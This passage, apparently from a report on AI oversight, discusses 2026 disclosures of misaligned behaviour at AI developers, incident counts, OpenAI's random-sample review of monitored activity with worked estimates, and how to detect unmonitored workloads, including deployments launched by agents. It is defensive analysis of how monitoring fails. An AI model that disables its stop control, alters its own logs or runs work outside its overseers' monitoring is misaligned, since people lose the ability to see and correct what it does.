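| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing | Means to oversee and interrupt the system | Law, from the same dates |

The plant and reactor rules developed over decades, and companies could predict fairly well what their equipment might do. Regulators writing rules for AI have had much less time and far fewer operating records. Even so, a one-sentence rule could require that the supervised system be unable to change its own log or disable its own stop control, and inspectors could test compliance.

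### Failures that nobody noticed

Nearly everything known about the October cases comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. The July incident has had more outside scrutiny, because the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, with six initial reports. These are useful, but six cases are too few to estimate how often monitoring fails, especially without a count of the workloads that ran normally.

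TechRadar's author counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the real number is over 80. Both figures include only incidents that somebody noticed. A developer could have a longer list because it monitors well and discloses frankly, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing companies. Counts for recent months are also likely to be incomplete, since one of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for 72 days and Google took about four months to confirm another incident.

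OpenAI has one procedure that could help estimate what its monitors miss. Its first layer of screening clears most activity, and NDTV Profit reports that the company sends a random 5% of the cleared activity for further review. If reviewers found three problems in that sample, the best estimate for all the cleared activity would be

3 / 0.05 = 60 problems, 57 of them in activity that nobody had reviewed.

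If reviewers found no problems in a sample of 50,000 items from a pool of one million, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the pool contained fewer than about 60. Both calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every problem they see.

Activity from frontier training and internal Codex use skips the first layer and goes straight to the reviewer model, so this sample cannot measure what that model misses. To measure that, OpenAI would need to plant test cases or have a different reviewer check some of the same activity.

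Sampling monitored activity cannot reveal a workload that was never monitored, which was the problem in July and again with the deployments that agents launched. To find such workloads, a developer has to compare the monitor's records with a list of jobs from another source. Control Room could supply that list, because the inference engines check an identifier for every job that requests model output. Any job on the list without matching monitoring records would be running unmonitored.
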